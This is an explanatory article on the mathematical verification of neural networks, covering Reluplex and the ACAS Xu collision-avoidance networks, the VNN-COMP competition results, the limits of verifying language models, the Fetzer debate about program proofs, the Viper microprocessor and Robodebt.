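| Mixed-integer programming | proof | yes | yes |
| Reluplex | proof | yes | yes |

The table assumes exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved that their algorithm is sound and complete, but their program used rounded numbers for speed. They added checks to keep the rounding error small and acknowledged that these do not guarantee soundness.

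### A failure that random tests can miss

Now suppose the property is that y is at most 1.9. In the case x1 ≥ x2, y equals 2·x2, which reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1). That input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

The inputs that violate the property form a small region beside that corner. Where x1 ≥ x2, they fill a triangle with an area of 0.00125, and where x1 < x2, another with an area of 0.0025. Together the triangles cover 0.00375 of the square. A tester who draws 100 inputs uniformly at random misses the region with probability 0.99625^100, or about 69%. With 1,000 draws, the probability is 2.3%.

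If the limit is 1.99 instead of 1.9, the failing region is a hundred times smaller, and 1,000 draws miss it about 96% of the time. The verifier still only has to find the largest value of y in two cases. A tester who tries the four corners would also find this failure, but in a network with many units there is no general reason to expect failures at the corners.

### Proofs about a collision avoidance system

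Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers trained 45 networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement for the table. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

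Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

One property covers an approaching intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" for any input in this region. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, seven of which appear below.

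| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proven, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proven, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proven | 7.8 hours |
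| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proven | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved each of the other three properties for one network. Across all ten properties, it checked 171 pairs of a network and a property. It proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5.

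The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable behaviour that the property was too strict to allow. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real error, in which the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

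The run times depended heavily on the size of the input region. The query that timed out for a single network allowed almost any distance, angle and speed. Katz and colleagues also took five arbitrary inputs and checked whether the advice stayed the same when every input value could change by up to δ. For one of them, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. For another, they proved the advice was stable for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05.

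A network with 300 units has 2^300 possible combinations of unit states, but Reluplex had to examine only a tiny fraction of them. The 42 proofs about an approaching intruder took 52,080 splits in total, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix the state of all the rest. On eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver tested solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

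Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. Checking whether following the advice keeps two aircraft apart requires analyzing the closed loop, with a model of how the aircraft move.

### Why no complete method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes", given the right evidence. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and a computer can check the counterexample by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

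The proof shows that a fast verifier could solve logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT, which is already known to be NP-complete. Such a puzzle is a list of clauses like "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause above, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one part of the clause is true, the inner sum is 1 or more, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. Otherwise the result is 0. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses. This is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

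This only works if every input is either 0 or 1. The constraint printed in the paper for this purpose also allows 0.5, but requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each input x between 0 and 1 fixes this. The equation holds only when x is 0 or 1.

ReLU units make a network difficult to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that activation functions can move the problem from P, the class of problems with efficient algorithms, to NP. Without them, a network is a single linear formula, which the simplex method can check.

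If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no complete verifier can answer every query in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, so a network trained to steer aircraft may be much easier to check. A complete verifier also always finishes if it has enough time. Interval bounds take little longer to compute than the network's output, but they may return no verdict.

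A counterexample is quick to check even when it was slow to find, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases. The 41 proofs in the first row of the table required more than 1.5 million splits.

### Decision trees and their votes

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is at most 40, and each path through them ends in a decision. An ensemble combines the votes of many trained trees. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) translates such ensembles into true-or-false statements that a SAT solver can search.

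His encoding has a variable for each threshold question and each node of a tree. An active node activates its left branch if the answer to its question is yes and its right branch if the answer is no. Further constraints keep the answers consistent across trees. For example, if an input is at most 10 in one tree, it cannot be above 20 in another. The remaining constraints count the votes and determine the winner.

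Suppose three decision trees vote on a loan. Tree A approves applicants with an income of at least 40, tree B approves those with a debt ratio of at most 35, and tree C approves those with an income of at least 60. The property to check is that no applicant with a debt ratio above 40 gets a majority. Tree B rejects every such applicant, so a counterexample needs approval from both A and C, which happens exactly when income is at least 60. The solver can therefore return the condition "income at least 60 and debt ratio above 40", which describes every applicant who violates the property.

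Trees allow this kind of answer because they only compare inputs with thresholds, so all inputs between neighbouring thresholds lead to the same votes. In one example, Gisolfi asked whether six trees could tie. The solver found a three-to-three tie for every input with x1 between 0.057 and 0.201 and x2 between −2.100 and −1.502. An engineer can list all the conditions under which a property fails by excluding each range the solver finds and searching again.

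Gisolfi also repeated eight of the ACAS Xu checks. The original lookup table was not public, so he generated a similar one, trained neural networks and a decision tree on it, and ran Reluplex on the networks. Checking the tree took between 4 seconds and 5 minutes per property. Reluplex took 5 to 2,500 times as long on six of the properties and timed out after 12 hours on the other two. Much of the difference comes from the tree being a simpler model, so these times do not show that either algorithm is better. The tree violated five of the eight properties even though it reproduced its training data perfectly, so perfect accuracy on that data did not guarantee that the properties held.

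A property can also come from an expert's rule of thumb. Gisolfi trained two ensembles to decide when a hospital alert needs a doctor, one on a doctor's labels and one on a nurse's. He checked both against six rules, such as "if blood oxygen is at most 75%, report a high-severity event". When he used a 50% voting threshold and checked only inputs very close to the training data, the nurse's model satisfied three rules and the doctor's model satisfied one. Neither model satisfied any rule over all inputs. The choice of which inputs to check matters as much as the rule, because some of those inputs were medically impossible, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic.

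### What a specification can require of a learned model

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a more industrial example to the verifiers' competition. It consists of three convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at many positions in the input. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) explains that the networks estimate the remaining useful life of a part such as a bearing, hydraulic pump or engine, so that an airline can plan maintenance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) adds that they could also inform pilots about the health of parts during a flight.

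Collins proposed three types of property for these networks. Local robustness means that small changes to a known input cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input a if every x within a distance ε of a has an output f(x) within a distance δ of f(a). For a bearing, the property might allow 1% noise in the sensor readings to change the estimate by at most 10 hours. It does not require the estimate to be right, so a network that is wrong by 500 hours at a can still be robust around a, with similarly wrong estimates for nearby inputs.

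Monotonicity concerns the direction in which an output changes when an input changes. Collins considers input shifts of between 5% and 20% from a given point. An engineer might require that the estimated life never rises when a vibration reading increases by that much. The output at the given point is a fixed number, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network. To prove monotonicity for all pairs of inputs, it would generally need two copies, as with the two loan applicants. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check robustness over all inputs and succeeded only on small networks. The two-unit network is easy to check without a second copy. Its formulas are 2·x2 and x1 + x2, so y never falls when either input rises.

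An "if-then" property requires the output to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. For example, if temperature and vibration are both very high, the estimated remaining life must be below 50 hours. If the input ranges cover everything the network may receive, the property applies to every output and can, for example, rule out a negative remaining life. Collins supplied several of these properties, with wider and narrower ranges.

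The example was also used in a joint project with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, on using formal methods to assess learned systems. Cofer (2023) lists estimating remaining useful life as the project's industrial use case.

Sometimes engineers already have a function that gives the correct output, and they train a network only to approximate it. They can then specify how large the network's error may be. In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins describes dividing the input space into regions and proving that the error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region. The method is for networks with few inputs and clear limits on each, because the number of regions grows very quickly as inputs are added.

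The notation can also limit what engineers specify. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language, could refer to only one network at a time and needed a couple of thousand lines to specify robustness for a single small image. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one specification.

A better specification language does not help when nobody can define the inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical description, so specifications approximate them with small regions around the training examples. For the braking network, engineers have no formula for all the pictures that show a pedestrian.

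## How far does mathematical checking reach for the models in use today?

The clearest public measure is VNN-COMP, the annual contest that α,β-CROWN won in 2026. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it reaches no verdict, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

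The main track in 2026 had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that it also came first among the seven tools ranked in 2025, when the main track had 16 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks change from year to year, the scores do not show how fast the field is improving.

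The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance allow a comparison over nine years. In 2017, Reluplex took 110 hours to complete 41 proofs of a single property and timed out on five queries in total. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Better hardware accounts for part of the gain.

A score of 94% covers only the chosen benchmarks, not the full range of questions an engineer might ask. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and proposers choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling, but several proposers removed the easiest instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting cases, still solved 46% of the instances.

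### Why the number of parameters misleads

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. This selection from the contest goes from the largest network to the smallest, with α,β-CROWN's results.

| Task | Parameters | What one property covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | One picture, with changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 proven |
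| Recognising objects indoors | 0.5 to 7.4 million | One view, with camera movements of, for example, 0.01 millimetres | 93 proven, 6 refuted, 1 open |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | One picture, with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels | 36 refuted, 9 open |
| Classifying small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, with changes of up to 1 brightness level in 255 | 123 proven, 77 open |
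| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 139 proven, 47 refuted |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within stated limits | 6 proven, 6 refuted |

The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet the tool left 77 of their 200 properties unresolved. Today's language models are also transformers, but these two have only two or three layers and classified about 60% of pictures correctly into ten categories. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, because transformers are so hard to verify.

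The size of the input region also matters. Each proof about VGG-16 covers one photograph and its near neighbours. Only the last row of the table, where the networks are tiny, includes a property that covers every state of a system. Even a small region contains a huge number of inputs. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can move up or down by two brightness levels, there are up to 5^3,072 possible pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

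Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied networks that were less accurate, and less often provably correct, when trained to withstand larger changes to a picture. He used certified training, which computes bounds on a network's outputs and adjusts the weights to keep those bounds tight. A network trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN also proved that no permitted change would alter the correct answer. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Kaulen also widened the two-level network, which raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the proven share to 60.3%. Widening it also raised the proportion of properties that timed out after 1,000 seconds from 6.6% to 14.3%.

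Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. A contest benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that their outputs stay the same but more units have an undecided state. For instance, suppose a ReLU unit receives a sum z that always lies between 0 and 2. The unit is never inactive, so a verifier needs no case split. An engineer could replace its output with

ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1

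which also equals z. The formula now contains two units whose states depend on whether z is above 1, and the verifier may have to consider both cases.

Transformers cause a different problem, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. A transformer divides its input into pieces and calculates a score for how strongly each piece should draw on every other piece, a mechanism called attention. Suppose both factors of a score equal v, which lies between −1 and 1. The score is then v², which is never negative, but interval bounds treat the factors separately and return [−1, 1]. Splitting the range of v tightens the bounds, but no finite number of cases makes v² linear. The network then turns the scores into proportions using exponentials and a division, which are also nonlinear. The exact methods for ReLU networks therefore don't work for transformers.

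### Can the verifiers be trusted?

A verifier may be sound on paper and still have errors in its code. Ladner and colleagues counted the wrong results of each tool in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had no errors. Most of these errors are less serious than they look. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that the property holds there. A false proof is more serious because there is no input to test. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed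 unless another tool finds one.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than any other tool. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT may use a better method, or some of its proofs may be false.

Two other benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error there. SobolBox, which is unsound by design, estimates the range of the outputs from samples and reports that a property holds if the estimated range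 excludes a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding can also cause errors, because most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A network that computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 would therefore output 0 instead of 1, and the property "the output is at least 0.5" would hold in exact arithmetic but fail on the computer. Practical errors are usually much smaller, but they vary with the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

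Rounding also led the organisers to change how they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. For example, the output y of the two-unit network from the previous section never exceeds 2, so the property that y stays below 2.00005 is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input (1, 1) would count as a counterexample, because its output of 2 is only 0.00005 below the limit. One tool could therefore score for proving the property and another for refuting it.

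Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers have calculated its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrides any tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output violates it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against the other tools. Ladner and colleagues concede that the fixed software also rounds its numbers, so a few borderline cases are still decided by convention.

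A more thorough remedy is to have verifiers write down their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a tool gives a counterexample when it reports "violated" but no evidence when it reports "proven", although such tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them. For the two-unit network, the proof that y is at least 0 would list the two cases and the formula for y in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that neither formula can be negative, regardless of how the verifier found the cases.

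Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require such proofs in the contest. One practical reason is Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It took second place, with 3,108 solved instances and no recorded errors. A small checker that people can read is more useful if an AI system writes the verifier.

### What can be proven about language models?

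A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, too many to test one by one. Texts also lack the near neighbours that pictures have. *NLP Verification Towards a General Methodology for Certifying Robustness* explains that every point in the space of images is a valid image, whereas sentences form a discrete set. Researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model.

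The contest includes one benchmark of this kind, safeNLP. Its networks recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice, so that a chatbot can respond appropriately. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used an existing language model to turn every version into a point defined by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around these points. The property holds if the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Of 1,080 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and refuted 662.

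These proofs cover any new wording whose embedding falls inside the box. But they apply only to a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not to the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. They don't cover a rewording that the language model places outside the box, even if a person would see no difference in meaning. A counterexample may also be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

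*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies verification to transformer classifiers themselves. The property is that the classification stays the same when someone swaps gendered words or synonyms. If a text has 20 words with five options each, there are about 95 trillion versions, so a set that encloses the embeddings of all of them is more practical than a list. The sets in this work are zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and several directions g1, g2 and so on, and contains every point

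c + β1·g1 + β2·g2 + …, with each β between −1 and 1

Unlike an interval, a zonotope records when two quantities depend on the same β. For example, if x = β1 and z = −β1, a zonotope gives exactly 0 for x + z, while intervals give [−2, 2]. When a calculation is not linear, the verifier encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope. This keeps the method sound, but it may not reach a verdict. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)*, which verifies language models with the zonotope tool CORA, notes that the same is usually true of verifiers for large networks.

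*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies mathematical checking to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Researchers who study how a model works often find a pattern on one text, such as an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) concentrating on certain words. The method checks whether the pattern still holds for every small change to the numbers that represent the text. One experiment examined 480 queries in GPT-2's first layer, covering 12 heads at eight positions in each of five texts. Another experiment covered the second of the model's twelve layers.

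Because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, this method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also contain products of the β values. A full description of one attention score would need about 590,000 terms. The researchers avoided storing them by calculating the bounds directly from the formula for the score, which cut the time to about one second per sample. They certified that a pattern of attention is stable, but a model can attend stably to the right words and still give a wrong answer.

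Other groups are trying to make verification practical for large networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the work over several graphics processors, using techniques developed for training very large models. The team behind NeuralSAT is developing ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values meant for large GPT models. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues from the same team verify parts of a network separately and combine the results.

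The two-unit network, for example, has output y = h1 − h2, and the property is that y is at least 0. Proving separate ranges for h1 and h2 is not enough, for the same reason that interval bounds gave no verdict. If the verifier instead proves that h1 is never smaller than h2, the property follows immediately. The verifier only has to handle one part of the network at a time, but a person or program must find a statement about the middle of the network that is provable for the previous part and strong enough for the next.

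*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses an understanding of how small transformers pick the largest number in a list to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists. If each number lies between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million lists of four numbers, which a computer can check one by one, but about 10^36 lists of twenty, which are too many to check. If researchers find that the model works by giving more attention to larger numbers, they can instead compare the attention for each pair of values. There are only 4,096 pairs, however long the list is. If the larger number gets sufficiently more attention in every pair, the model is right on every list of the given length.

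This proof is short because the task is simple and has an exact definition. Most uses of a language model have no comparable definition of a correct output. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that no adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning exists yet, and that solvers and bound-based methods so far work only for small networks. It predicts that these methods will become feasible for individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The VGG-16 results suggest that the limit to small networks is too strict for some architectures, but it is a fair description for language models.

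### Replacing the model with a smaller one

Engineers can also extract a simpler model from a large one and verify the simpler one. VIPER, a method published in 2018, does this for networks that choose a series of actions. It runs a decision tree, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and adds those records to the tree's training data. Situations in which a wrong action would make the outcome much worse get more weight. A solver can check the resulting tree far more easily than the network.

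A proof about the tree applies only to the tree. Suppose a tree brakes in 99% of the situations in which the original network brakes, and a solver proves that the tree always brakes for an obstacle two seconds away. If the car uses the network, the proof does not establish what happens in the remaining 1%. If the car uses the tree, the proof applies, but the car loses whatever the network learned that the tree could not copy. A tree that tests one input at a time is also badly suited to camera images, because a single pixel means very little. Gisolfi's tree for collision avoidance showed that even copying the training data perfectly is not enough.

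A proof about a model extracted from a network can carry over to the network if a verifier also shows that the two never differ by more than a known amount. One contest benchmark checks a similar claim for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers had approximated the network with a set of linear formulas, each for a small region, and the tools had to check that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and refuting one. But this network has only four inputs, and the tools had to analyse the network itself, which extraction was supposed to avoid.

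### Is general verification impossible?

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure can certify in general that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it meets a stated objective over its full range of inputs. Such a procedure would have to be sound, complete and fast, and Agarwal argues that it can have any two of these properties but not all three.

Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The reason is that, for any program p, one can build a new program that runs p and then answers every question correctly. If p never stops, the new program never answers. A checker that could always determine whether the new program answers correctly could therefore determine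 whether p ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every p.

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models do not meet this condition, because they have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision. For these models, the argument relies instead on the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, which means that a complete verifier will probably be slow on some networks. Rice's theorem also concerns a single checker for all programs. It does not prevent people from proving a property of one particular program, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did.

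Agarwal's other argument is that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs. In the example, a system takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most a set limit, here 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input there cannot tell them apart. Agarwal calculates that for any n test inputs, the limit can be set so that a sound tester has to reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine test inputs, that width is 0.05.

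The argument works for black-box testing, but a verifier can also read the threshold. If the weights contain θ = 0.04, comparing that value with 0.05 is enough to reach a verdict. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure access to the system, but the proof assumes that two systems with the same outputs on the tested inputs must receive the same verdict. The proof therefore leaves out the option of examining the system's internal structure, which is how Dijkstra answered the multiplier problem.

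In an experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied interval bounds to smaller squares inside it. The bounds proved the property for a square covering 49% of the region, which contains infinitely many inputs. For squares covering 64% or more, they were too loose to prove or disprove it. This mainly shows the weakness of interval bounds, although Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the theorem. Branch and bound routinely handles ACAS Xu networks with 300 units, so it would probably settle this case with a proof or a counterexample.

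Neither argument rules out proofs over restricted domains, as Agarwal acknowledges. Complete solvers can check networks of moderate size, and bounding methods can check larger ones over limited regions. Agarwal considers the verification itself easier than ensuring that such a region covers the inputs a system will receive.

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds has objected, more practically, that a model's weights are intractable to reason about. This is too strong as a general claim, because each of the 1,982 proofs by α,β-CROWN involves reasoning about weights, and 18 of them involve 138 million weights. The objection is much more convincing for the broad behaviour of language models. Even in the small transformers that pick the largest number, the weights did not fit the researchers' explanation exactly. The proofs had to allow for the worst combined effect of these irregularities,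 and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the way they add up as a main obstacle to short proofs with useful bounds.

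## How does a proof connect to the conditions in which the system works?

Every proof described so far relates one mathematical object to another. Whether it tells anyone much about a car on a wet road depends on a chain that starts with what people need and ends with a machine in use. For the braking car, reduced to the single unit that computes z = 2v − d + 5 from the speed v and the distance d, the chain looks like this:

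| Stage | In the braking car | What can break here |
|---|---|---|
| Real need | People on the road should not get hurt | Nobody has asked everyone affected, such as the driver behind |
| Written requirement | The car must brake in time for any obstacle | The text leaves out part of the need, or breaks a law |
| Formal specification | The car brakes whenever d ≤ 2v | Two seconds' distance may be too short to count as "in time" |
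| Environment model | The obstacle stands still, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second | The road is icy, or the obstacle moves |
| System model | Brake when z > 0 | The program in the car rounds numbers or uses other units |
| Deployed system | The actual sensors, computer and brakes | A sensor is dirty, or a part wears out |

The proof about this unit used only the specification and the system model, and it held at every speed. Adding the environment model limits the speeds at which the car can stop in time. A car travelling at v m/s and decelerating at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If it starts braking when the obstacle is 2v metres away, it stops in time only if v²/(2a) ≤ 2v, which simplifies to v ≤ 4a. With a = 6, the limit is 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. On ice, with a = 2, it is 29 km/h. A car travelling at 100 km/h on ice would therefore hit the obstacle even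 if it braked exactly as the proven property requires.

### The Viper microprocessor

Viper, an early commercial product labelled "verified", had problems at several of these stages. Researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed this microprocessor in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. They described it at several levels of detail so that others could prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. Cohn describes these proofs, which she carried out at the University of Cambridge, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*.

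She found errors in the two most abstract descriptions, but the finished chips did not seem to have them. The chips were already in production when she began work on the second description, and the manufacturer had apparently worked from different documents, so the proofs were about something other than the chip on sale.

The third description was partly a diagram, which Cohn had to translate into logic. In her first attempt, she swapped the names of two lines, then derived plausible results from the faulty version. She found the mistake only later, by chance.

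The proof linking the first two descriptions also covered less than the word "verified" suggests. Both descriptions used the same undefined symbol for the arithmetic unit. If ⊕ stands for whatever that unit does, a prover can show that one description gives a ⊕ b whenever the other does, without showing that ⊕ adds correctly. The top description also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could show that resetting works. The makers were already marketing Viper as a verified chip before a third proof, covering the arithmetic, was complete.

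Cohn concluded that logic applies to neither a chip nor an intention, so people can only verify one model against another. Nobody can prove that either model matches what it describes.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer had drawn a harsher conclusion in *Program verification* (1988), that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove theorems about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. But a program, in his account, is a causal model of an algorithm. It makes a physical machine do things, and only experience can show what the machine will do.

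In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten researchers including Ardis and Basili accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said that people who verify programs had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had. Hoare's own statements support both sides. In *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Rapaport (2012) quotes him as claiming that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Rapaport also quotes Hoare promising "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which concedes most of Fetzer's point.

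In his reply to ten critics, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless. He objected to people who pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

Other critics agreed that claims about running programs are empirical but disputed how much follows from this. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* summarises several of their arguments. Bevier, Smith and Young, who verified systems professionally, pointed out that a model can describe a computer down to its logic gates, where the gap between model and machine is that between a physical AND gate and the function "a and b". Anyone who thinks this gap invalidates the model would also have to reject mathematical models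 in physics. Dobson and Randell came close to Popper's position, holding that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can be falsified but never proved, and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

Barwise thought both sides had a point. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the common mistake of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Mathematicians do this while they work, and it helps them, but they have to stop when the proof is finished. They can then claim only that the theorem describes the machine if the model fits it. All applied mathematics is conditional in this way, and models of computers are better than most because people built the computers and know how they work.

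On this reading, Fetzer was right that certainty is unavailable, but a proof still changes what people have to find out by observation. Before a proof about the housing benefit program, they have to check each of 5,001 incomes separately. Afterwards, the main open question is whether the computer carries out instructions according to its model. That question is the same for every program on the machine, and millions of users test it daily.

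Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified seL4 kernel, what its developers still test. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also check the specification by testing whether the verified code offers programmers what they expected. In the cases Paulson knows of, the bugs found were in unverified parts.

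### Robodebt

A system can also fail because the written requirement is wrong, and neither a better model nor a better verifier will fix that. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office and, if the person did not supply payslips, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported, but Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

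Under the invented housing benefit, averaging a claimant's income can create a false debt. Suppose a woman earns 3,200 euros a month from January to June and nothing from July to December. She claims only in the second half of the year and receives 400 euros a month, as the rules require. Her annual income is 19,200 euros, an average of 1,600 a month. A program that uses this average for every month calculates that she was entitled to nothing and bills her for 2,400 euros.

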